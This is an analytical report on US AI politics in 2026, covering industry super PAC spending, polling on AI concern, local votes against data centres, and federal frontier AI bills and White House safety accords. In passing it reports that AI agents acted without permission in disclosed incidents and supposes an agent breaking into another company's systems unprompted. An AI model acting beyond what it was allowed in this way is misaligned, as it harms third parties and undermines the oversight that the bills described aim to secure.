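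Most of this research measures money given or spent, but the Fairshake model works partly through the threat of spending. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how a group can influence a legislator by threatening to support the opponent. If the threat works, the money never appears in any record. Leading the Future's unspent $20 million could therefore mean that it had given up on close races or that it was keeping a credible threat for later. Paul Jorgensen, who studies campaign finance at the University of Texas Rio Grande Valley, told the Texas Tribune that the spending "will certainly have an effect on how members of Congress vote". His prediction is reasonable, but by the end of 2026 Congress had held no clear vote on frontier AI that could test it.

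### Did the threat work?

If super PAC spending had deterred legislators, they would have dropped AI bills or avoided the subject. The clearest case of a bill failing under pressure in 2026 was Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill in Utah, but the pressure came from the White House, and the bill failed before the super PACs had spent most of their money. Fiefia then made AI money an issue in his state Senate campaign and won in June, Axios reported. He said he would keep working on AI policy. In New York, Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced a stricter follow-up to the RAISE Act in May, while the campaign against his co-sponsor was under way.

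These are only two legislators, and both had already committed themselves publicly. Deterrence would work best on legislators with no record on AI, who could avoid trouble by never sponsoring a bill, and nobody would notice. Some donors saw this as a real danger. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a crypto investment fund, told Curi that he began giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising, because he did not want politicians to feel unable to speak. Other donors gave her similar reasons.

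Their response is better documented than the fear. Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of Bores's defeat, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. The timing supports that explanation, though the organisers had an interest in giving it. Bores, a state legislator who might have remained little known outside New York, became a national symbol of the fight over AI regulation. He told The Intercept that the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

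Opponents also used the industry's money against the candidates it supported. Democrats used the issue well beyond "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina they criticised Buckhout for her support from an AI super PAC. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with advertisements about holding technology companies accountable, compared with two advertisements that mentioned "Big Tech" between 2020 and 2024. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its 2026 count includes messages about more than AI money, so the comparison exaggerates the change. But campaigns usually test a message before paying to broadcast it, and many evidently thought this one would help.

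The backlash also affected the donors. Brockman dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had reasons to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign that its president had funded, but his remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry was confident and could punish its critics at will.

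Both networks still described the election as a step towards more influence. Leading the Future said it was "committed to a multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 would show "who actually cares". It had told Curi in October that AI legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and that anyone serious about safety should therefore build a broad coalition. By then it had supported more than 15 Democrats and more than 25 Republicans. Most of its candidates in safe seats will be in Congress when such legislation comes up. Carson said of Public First, "We showed our might", although the candidate it spent the most on and most of the Republicans it backed had lost.

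Guardrails Alliance was more open about wanting to frighten politicians, and said its goal was "to make AI money politically toxic". Its executive director, Shaunna Thomas, had set a sensible test in October: candidates who took the money would have to lose, and people would have to see the money as a central reason. Several did lose, but the Democratic wave makes it hard to show that people saw the money as a central reason. Some Democrats objected to the group's attacks on members of their own party, which they feared would help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

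The threat from AI super PACs seems weaker after November than it was in June. Crypto's experience also suggests this, since Brown's return to the Senate reversed the defeat that had made lawmakers fear Fairshake. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear the crypto groups. But they also know that 2026 was an unusually good year for Democrats, and a Republican in a safe seat who angered Leading the Future would face the network's spending in a primary, where outside money has more effect.

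Intimidation would be hardest to detect in state legislatures. Their races are cheap and attract little press coverage, and $1.2 million from a Meta-backed committee covered several contests in the Texas primaries. The two committees that had not begun spending held $65 million between them. If that money discourages legislators from sponsoring AI bills in 2027, the main sign will be the absence of such bills, particularly in states where no legislator has yet built a reputation on the issue.

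## Did public opposition to AI offset the industry's money?

AI companies spent far more on politics in 2026 than in 2023, but still lost several of the fights they cared about most. One explanation is that voters had begun to pay attention. If money mainly buys influence over matters the public ignores, an industry can grow richer and still lose power as it becomes more visible. This explanation fits the fights over data centres and preemption fairly well, but it fits frontier safeguards less well because few voters seem to have had them in mind.

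### Why attention might matter more than money

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper developed this theory in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011), a study of the rules on corporate control, such as those on takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. These rules matter a great deal to managers, but most voters find them dull. Culpepper concluded that managers largely got to write the rules because they could lobby effectively and legislators deferred to them, not because they donated to campaigns. The closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), summarizes the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up".

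In *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021), Culpepper argues that voters influence governments only when governments think voters are watching, and that the public can watch only a few issues at once. Public attention doesn't guarantee that business will lose. Swiss businesses united against a popular initiative on executive pay and lost, but they won an equally public vote on inheritance tax by presenting the tax as a threat to small firms.

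Broader studies have found similar results. American Affairs describes research by Mark Smith that covered more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it. *When and why does business lose*, a study of 70 European Union laws proposed between 2008 and 2010, found that businesses were less successful than citizen groups overall, but could protect their interests when few groups were fighting over a law.

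For AI, the theory predicts that companies will do best on technical provisions, such as revenue thresholds and audit dates, and worst on provisions that affect children, jobs or household bills. It also predicts that lobbying will achieve more than election spending. Much of the record fits these predictions. Amendments that few voters are likely to have noticed removed SB 53's audits and most of its maximum fine. The moratorium passed the House almost unnoticed, then collapsed once it drew attention. SB 1047 was in the news all summer, but Newsom could veto it at little political risk because few Californians knew what it did.

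But an analyst can easily make the theory fit after the fact by deciding that an issue must have been quiet because business won. Polls provide a separate measure of how much the public cared.

### Concern came first, attention later

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. It was 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026. In the June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults, only 9% were more excited than concerned.

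General unease about AI was almost the same in 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as in 2026, so it can't explain why the industry did worse in 2026.

Concern about AI has changed more within the parties than in the public overall. Republicans used to be more concerned than Democrats, but a Pew analysis reposted as *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) found the parties about level, with 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited, in what appears to be the 2025 survey. Democrats are now clearly more worried about the pace of development. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, as did 64% of adults overall. Only 8% of adults said it was developing too slowly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

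Support for regulation is broad and has grown a little. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 66% of Americans in favour of more regulation in October, up from 60% the previous December, and 12% in favour of less. Majorities of Democrats (74%), Republicans (61%) and independents (56%) wanted more. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but its politics are unlikely to fully explain majorities this large in all three groups. A bigger problem is that respondents can favour "more regulation" without giving anything up or choosing a policy. Someone who wants labels on fake videos and someone who wants a government veto over new models would give the same answer.

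Whether people rank AI above other problems is a harder test, and the answer depends heavily on how pollsters ask. The table compares two Navigator surveys, including one of battleground districts (Navigator Research, 2026), with two sets of post-election results. One set is from *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (CBS News, 2026). The other is from the Republican polling firm Cygnal, whose founder, Brent Buchanan, described it at an event covered in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

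| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May 2026, 1,500 likely voters in battleground districts | The most important issue for Congress | 1% chose AI |
| Navigator Research, October 2026, national | Up to five priorities for the president and Congress | 21% included AI |
| CBS News exit polls, November 2026 | Whether data centres were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |
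| Cygnal, after the election, as reported by Mills | What drove their vote | 1% chose AI |

These results are compatible. Very few people voted mainly because of AI, about a fifth thought it deserved serious attention, and most had a view on data centres when asked. The economy mattered far more to voters. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten called it the country's most important issue.

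The share of Americans who put AI among their top five priorities tripled from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, after reaching 11% in August and 16% in September. In October, Navigator Research found AI level with crime and taxes, but well behind the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%) and healthcare (41%).

Politicians may have been slow to notice public opposition to AI. In April, only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among the three most important issues for voters, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). If Culpepper is right, such expectations matter as much as voters' actual views. The November results probably raised that share.

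### Forty-one votes on data centres

Data centres were the one part of the AI industry that Americans could vote on directly. On 3 November, towns and counties in ten states decided 41 local measures, and the side that wanted limits won 40. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports 27 approved measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and 12 partial ones. Voters also rejected 13 measures that would have supported or eased construction. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for large developments.

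Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven. Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury, all in Ohio, banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A Wisconsin community will require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Some other measures were only advisory.

Many of the results were lopsided. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan group, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won all ten. One of its organisers listed several Ohio measures that passed with more than 70% of the vote (Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). An affiliate of Leading the Future had advertised heavily in the state for the industry's side. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same event as Buchanan, saw little difference in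 how Democratic and Republican areas voted on the restrictions.

These towns were not a random sample. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*), so they tended to appear where opponents had already organised. But CBS News found that large majorities of voters nationally, including most Republicans, also did not want a data centre in their community.

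The results still exaggerate the public's leverage over AI companies. A developer that wants to build needs land, zoning approval and a power connection, and opponents can try to block the project at each of these steps. The veto points for a new frontier safeguard favour the companies instead, so the same amount of public anger will stop many more building projects than it will produce laws.

Local measures also let voters bypass governors. After Maine's governor vetoed a statewide moratorium on data centres in 2026, opponents across the country turned to the ballot, according to MultiState. Supporters of frontier safeguards had to accept weaker safeguards when they needed a governor's approval. They could try ballot measures in the 23 states that allow citizens to propose them, which include California but not New York. A statewide campaign would be expensive, though, and voters would have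 to care about audits and incident reports as much as they care about their electricity bills.

### Electricity bills and human control

Opponents' concerns about data centres were mostly local. Jamil Davis, who organises for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up "almost every time" he asked people about their problems. Trapnell lists worries about water, noise, land and pressure on the power grid. Mahoney also describes a longer fight against pollution in Black communities, with roots in the campaign against xAI's facility in Memphis.

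A company could settle most of these complaints by paying for its own power, recycling its water or building in a less populated area, without making its models safer. A ban in Granville, Ohio, does not change what a developer must test before releasing a model. If enough states stopped construction, developers would have less computing power and progress might slow, but a few dozen local limits are more likely to move projects elsewhere.

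About eight in ten American adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. That is a large majority for a goal close to the purpose of frontier safeguards. But few people would tell a pollster that they opposed human control, and the question didn't include any particular rule or trade-off.

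Navigator Research's poll is more informative because it made people choose between their worries about AI. Safety and security was a top-two concern for 44% of respondents, compared with 35% each for the economy and effects on society. But the safety option covered scams and cyberattacks as well as dangerous weapons and threats to humanity, so the poll doesn't show how many respondents were thinking of catastrophe.

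Conversations with voters suggest that loss of control bothers people in a more everyday sense. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said at the event Mills covered that voters felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, and weren't angry about any one thing AI had done. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups called data centres "soulless" buildings, and others wondered whether the centres would expand surveillance. Campaigners who knocked on doors in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Nevada heard about bills, lost jobs and surveillance in immigration enforcement, according to In These Times' *Big Tech’s Millions Backfired in the Midterms*. They were organising against large technology companies and may have heard what they expected, but even they reported little about humans losing control of AI.

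Persily thought the wider anxiety influenced how people saw data centres, but he warned against dismissing practical objections to them as irrational. That seems right and helps explain why a single data centre could attract opponents with such different worries. But those opponents wouldn't necessarily support a law on frontier models.

### What raised attention in 2026

Attention to AI grew fastest in the last months before the election. The share of people who put it among their top priorities rose by four points in the eight months to August, then by ten in the next two. In that period, AI companies disclosed incidents in which their agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) had acted without permission, and candidates were advertising against data centres and the industry's money. A September poll covered by PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified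 before the midterms* (2026) found that concern about AI's environmental effects had also grown over the year.

The timing and the high ranking of safety among people's worries in October are both consistent with an effect from the incidents. But Navigator Research did not ask about the incidents, and its published results include no earlier ranking of worries for comparison. The campaign was also most intense in those same weeks. To separate the two effects, a pollster could ask the same people about AI just before and after a disclosure, or show an account of an incident to a random half of a sample. The incidents are a plausible cause of some of the rise, but the size of their effect is unknown from the polling here.

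If alarming incidents do move public opinion, that would support the rival view that leverage grows with the threat. Support for safeguards would then depend partly on public failures and on companies admitting them. A developer that expects a backlash has some reason to disclose less, which is a good argument for making incident reports compulsory before the public gets angry.

### Could the opposition fade?

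This opposition may be broad but shallow. Voters may move on to the next problem while the companies keep their lobbyists. Culpepper found that this often happens. Ireland's bargains with American technology companies and Hungary's with German carmakers survived financial crises and years of populist politics, partly because both countries had built their economies around those investors. California's dependence on AI revenue could protect companies in the same way.

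AI's low ranking among voters' priorities supports the objection, as does the lack of a party that voters trust on the issue. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Anxiety and opposition could also fall as more people use AI. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of adults did not use chatbots, and Navigator found that frequent users of AI were more hopeful than anxious.

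But the evidence so far suggests that opposition won't fade quickly. Concern has stayed at or above 50% since 2023, even as AI became much more common, and 62% of frequent AI users still want more regulation. Opponents of data centres have also formed organisations and secured rules that will outlast their anger. Ohio already had 125 local moratoriums before November's votes (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums*), and a ban in a city charter stays in force until someone repeals it, even if voters lose interest. High electricity bills also remind people of their complaint every month.

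Frontier safeguards have fewer of these advantages. Their supporters still rely heavily on Anthropic's money, and publishing a safety framework doesn't change anyone's monthly bills. Public attention seems to have helped the safeguards most when people were defending existing state laws of all kinds against preemption.

Hungary also illustrates how a government can satisfy public anger by acting against only some businesses. After the financial crisis it imposed punishing taxes on unpopular foreign banks but kept making deals with German carmakers. American politicians could do something similar with AI. The governors-elect of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses on new data centres, and PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) describes hard-line positions on data centres among the Democrats who won governorships in Texas,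 Ohio and Georgia. A governor could keep a promise to pause data centres and still let lobbyists remove the audits from a frontier AI bill, because few of the voters who wanted the pause would be following the amendments.

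## Is Congress closer to binding AI safeguards at the end of 2026?

At the end of 2026, the AI bills before Congress were much stricter than a year earlier, but Congress had passed none of them. In June the leading proposal offered outside audits in exchange for three years without state rules on AI development. The three main bills in December would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. But these bills had fewer Republican sponsors, and from January 2027 a Democratic Congress will need a Republican president's signature.

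### Audits in exchange for preemption

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of an AI bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office describes frontier rules much like those in SB 53. They use the same $500 million revenue threshold, require published safety frameworks and set deadlines for reporting incidents.

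The draft also restored several provisions that California had cut. Large developers would have to hire a licensed outside auditor, which the draft calls an independent verification organisation. The auditor would check whether the company followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough. Fines could reach $1 million a day, and whistleblower protections would cover contractors as well as employees.

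In return, states would lose for three years the power to enforce laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models. This preemption would not cover laws on how people use AI, general laws, or common-law claims such as negligence. Musicians, parents and consumer groups, who had helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, could keep most of the laws they cared about. But the preemption would suspend frontier safeguards such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

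Federal standards would not have filled the gap, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, would have written only voluntary ones. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

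The draft had opponents on the other side too. The White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the bill was unlikely to get out of committee, because some companies and several members of Congress opposed it. Its lead sponsors also had little power over the schedule. Both sat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, but IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that neither held a leadership post there.

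### The July bill

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised version as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. It dropped the draft's sections on education, jobs and research and made most of the frontier rules stricter. The details below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) by Trahan's office.

The bill divided developers into tiers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A "very large" one had revenue above $5 billion and had spent at least $10 billion. This partly answered the complaint that SB 53's revenue threshold misses companies that build powerful models before they earn much. A laboratory with $60 million in revenue and $1.5 billion in spending would have been exempt from the main duties under the June draft, but not under the July bill.

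Large developers would need an annual audit of whether they complied with the Act and their own frameworks. Very large developers would also need a licensed auditor to assess their safety measures continuously, with access to unredacted records at any time. An auditor who concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.

The secretary could then restrict or suspend the model, including its development and internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, renewable only after a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day. SB 1047 would only have let California's attorney general ask a court to intervene.

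The July bill would also close one of the worst gaps in the state laws by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, even if nobody is hurt.

Its safety benchmark was weaker. Auditors would ask whether a company had reduced catastrophic risk enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed the remaining risk. A model that might speed up drug discovery could pass that test while still carrying a serious risk of mass casualties, and auditors have no reliable way to estimate either the benefits or the risk.

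Preemption became narrower but might last longer, since the summary, unlike the June version, gives no end date. The clause would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws it targets. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected to the preemption and to the loss of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

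The bill still had support in both parties. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republicans among its sponsors: Obernolte, Erin Houchin and Scott Franklin. The conservative Alliance for a Better Future, which later spent on Republican Senate candidates, praised the bill, according to Capitol Releases. Another bipartisan bill that month, from California Democrat Ted Lieu, would have let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

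But LegiScan shows H.R. 9925 still in the Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was sent when introduced, and the House never voted on it.

### The Senate talks

The next attempt came from the Senate, after AI companies had disclosed several incidents involving their agents over the summer. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill within a week. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) quoted an aide and a lobbyist who said the senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The draft would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington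 block unsafe models*).

Supporters of safeguards did not accept this trade. On 16 September a coalition sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026), asking for independent audits of advanced models and mandatory standards written by the government. It also told Congress not to remove strong state laws in return for weaker federal ones.

In 2025, few of the groups that fought the moratorium were mainly worried about losing control of advanced AI. The September letter was almost entirely about that risk, and its signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Common Sense Media and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. Many members of the coalition adopted frontier safety as a cause of their own, although a preemption bill limited to frontier laws might have been expected to split them. Signing a letter, however, takes much less effort than running a long campaign.

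By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce any bipartisan bill before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Sanders had already gone much further, with a bill to permanently ban AI far beyond human ability and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). His bill had little chance of passing, but it made proposals for licensing and audits look moderate.

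### Three bills without preemption

After the midterms, sponsors stopped offering preemption. On 19 November, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. The same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy outlined the SAFE AI Act, and they released a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported.

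*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. It calls SAFE and MONITOR the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills to date, and describes the lack of preemption of stronger state laws as a remarkable shift in what was politically acceptable. The table's last three columns mainly follow this comparison, and the first two follow Trahan's summaries.

| | June draft | FRONTIER, July | FRONTIER, revised | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
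|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | CAISI, in Commerce | New under secretary in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce | New regulator in Commerce, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests or audits | Licensed auditors | Licensed auditors | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Power to block models | Courts can stop violations | Emergency orders | Yes | Yes; release needs approval | Yes, including emergency orders |
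| Binding standards | Companies write their own frameworks | Minimum requirements for frameworks | No federal safety standards | Models must qualify for approval | Government-set safety standards |
| Liability | Fines; auditors shielded from some claims | Fines | None noted | None noted | Developers liable for models' unintended acts against others |
| Preemption | Laws on model development, for three years | New state duties on frontier risk | Not of stronger laws | Not of stronger laws | Not of stronger laws |
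| Sponsors | Both parties | Both parties | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats, one Republican |
| Stage in December | Replaced by FRONTIER | In committee | Summary published | Introduced | Discussion draft |

MONITOR would revive the licensing system that Sam Altman suggested to senators in 2023, and developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

SAFE goes further. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, which matters because a developer's most capable model may do dangerous work long before the public can use it. The liability rule would apply, for example, if an AI agent broke into another company's systems without anyone telling it to. CAISI could also limit how quickly companies' AI capabilities grow or the resources they use to develop new models, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues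 think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors presented SAFE as a minimum that states could exceed, and Maloy said it would leave room for "Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Her support matters beyond her own vote because she is a Utah Republican who was helping to write a much stronger federal bill months after Utah's own frontier AI bill failed against White House opposition.

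Federal proposals became stricter, unlike SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which were weakened before becoming law. But this comparison makes Congress look better than it should, because sponsors can write almost anything into a bill that nobody expects to pass before the session ends. The state bills lost their audit requirements and release bans only when they needed approval from a committee or a governor, and no federal bill had reached that stage.

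Removing preemption also seems to have made the bills harder to pass. At least three House Republicans sponsored FRONTIER when it would have stopped new state rules. Obernolte had not formally signed on to the revised version, although Trahan said the two were still talking. Preemption was what many Republicans and companies most wanted from a federal law, and Democrats stopped offering it before anyone had accepted a different trade.

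### What the White House can require

The administration had treated state AI laws as the problem to solve since December 2025. Its attitude to the risks of AI began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Bullock describes a remarkable shift in what senior officials said and did after months of dismissing national security risks from AI. Trump signed an executive order on AI safety and cybersecurity shortly before the June draft appeared.

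On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", a four-point plan based on independent audits and stronger internal controls. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which later accounts list under SpaceX. The commitment is morally rather than legally binding, and Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

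The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House's AI task force met the companies. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which officials call the SI Force. By 31 December each company has to create an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported further deadlines in January for control standards and board reviews. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quoted a description of the accord as "nonbinding".

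Some of the administration's other demands may be closer to orders. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), an automated news summary and so a weak source, reports that on 9 October the White House began requiring AI companies to report security incidents and fix their causes. It adds that officials had not explained how they would punish companies that refused. A president generally needs authority from Congress to impose lasting duties on private companies, so such a rule could be hard to enforce against a company that challenged it in court.

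Companies may comply anyway. They need federal contracts, export licences and permits for power plants, and none of them would want a public quarrel with the president after an accident. Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's licensing would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If developers already wait for the government's agreement before releasing their strongest models, this informal control could be stricter in practice than any state law. But it would depend entirely on what officials chose to ask for, and this president or the next could drop it.

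The accord could still make legislation easier. If six of the largest AI companies hire auditors by New Year, lawmakers will find it harder to argue, as California's lawmakers did, that the auditing industry is too young for mandatory audits. The companies would also have done the initial work of opening their records, so a legal duty would add less of a burden.

The accord could equally give Congress an excuse to wait. It probably did not cause the Senate talks to stall, since news of the breakdown appeared on the day of the signing, but an undecided senator could now point to audits that companies had accepted without a law. The coalition had warned in its letter that companies decide how much to disclose when transparency is voluntary.

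Most binding rules made specifically for frontier developers were therefore still state laws such as SB 53. Developers also had to obey older, general laws on fraud, negligence and computer crime.

### What the companies asked for

Schiff wrote in September that he was glad the largest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). He found the idea of independent monitors inside the companies especially promising. But the companies' proposals differed greatly from one another, and sometimes a single company's proposals changed from month to month.

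In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. It required outside evaluations, but evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what made a model safe. To stop a dangerous model, the department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause the developer, users and the public. The draft would have preempted state laws on frontier models and stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

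In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the proposal could "slam" an open policy window shut. With state laws gone and the department unable to write standards, only another act of Congress could have strengthened the rules. Bullock warned that auditors without licences would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that supported SB 1047, pointed out that the draft did not direct courts to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model alone. He thought the draft might make such a model harder to stop than under existing law.

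Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Hashim himself said the draft had good rules on security, escaped models and automated AI research, some of them better than FRONTIER's.

A better defence of Anthropic's draft is that officials can abuse a power to block models. A commerce secretary who could halt any model without going to court could threaten a company for criticising the president. Hashim thought the draft reflected Anthropic's experience of being targeted by a "capricious executive branch". But a court that need not defer to experts is a poor remedy when a model might do great harm within days. FRONTIER's approach seems better because the secretary could act at once but would have to give reasons,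 defend them at a hearing and renew the order every 90 days.

Dario Amodei asked for much more a month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government authority to block risky training. He also proposed that a developer wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. He still opposed a general pause. Criticism of Anthropic's October draft may have influenced the change, but so may the election or the year's incidents.

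David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had helped lead the 2025 push for preemption, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A licence or a compulsory wait could hurt newcomers most if it applied to everyone, but thresholds like FRONTIER's would greatly reduce that harm. Franklin, a Republican sponsor, said the bill focused on only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A start-up that has not spent $1 billion on AI would escape most of the burden.

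Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting rules strict enough to keep rivals out, while safety advocates such as Hashim thought it wanted rules weak enough to protect itself. The October draft fits Hashim's charge better, since its self-certified auditors and hard-to-use blocking power would have put little burden on any competitor. Sacks's charge is more plausible for the November plan, but that plan would also restrict Anthropic's own fastest route to better models.

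Hashim and colleagues noted that OpenAI leaders Altman and Greg Brockman, who had helped fund Leading the Future, put forward a different idea on 30 November in a call for people to "remain in control of the future". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), developers would agree on limits to how far AI could exceed human ability, and would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text.

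Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, answered within days that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and that developers could game it (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026). A limit agreed among companies would also last only as long as each company wanted it to, unless a law made it compulsory. SAFE's power to set bounds on capability growth could make such a limit compulsory, and CAISI would not have to use perplexity.

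These changes of position gave supporters of safeguards useful allies. When told that a rule is impossible, lawmakers can now point to a chief executive who has asked for something similar. But company support usually comes with conditions that become clear only in legislative text. Amodei's essay and Anthropic's October draft both called for outside evaluation, yet evaluators who certify themselves might catch very little.

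### What the next Congress can do

Bills that Congress has not passed die when its term ends in early January 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce FRONTIER and MONITOR, and SAFE still has no final text. Democrats will then control both chambers, so they will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor. That removes the obstacle that stopped H.R. 9925.

The later veto points remain, and Democrats can't reach 60 votes in the Senate or override a veto without Republicans. Trump signed the September accord, and his task force is setting deadlines for the kind of audits that FRONTIER would require, so he has not rejected all federal oversight of AI. But he has spent a year trying to replace state AI laws with a single national standard, and the December bills would leave those laws in place.

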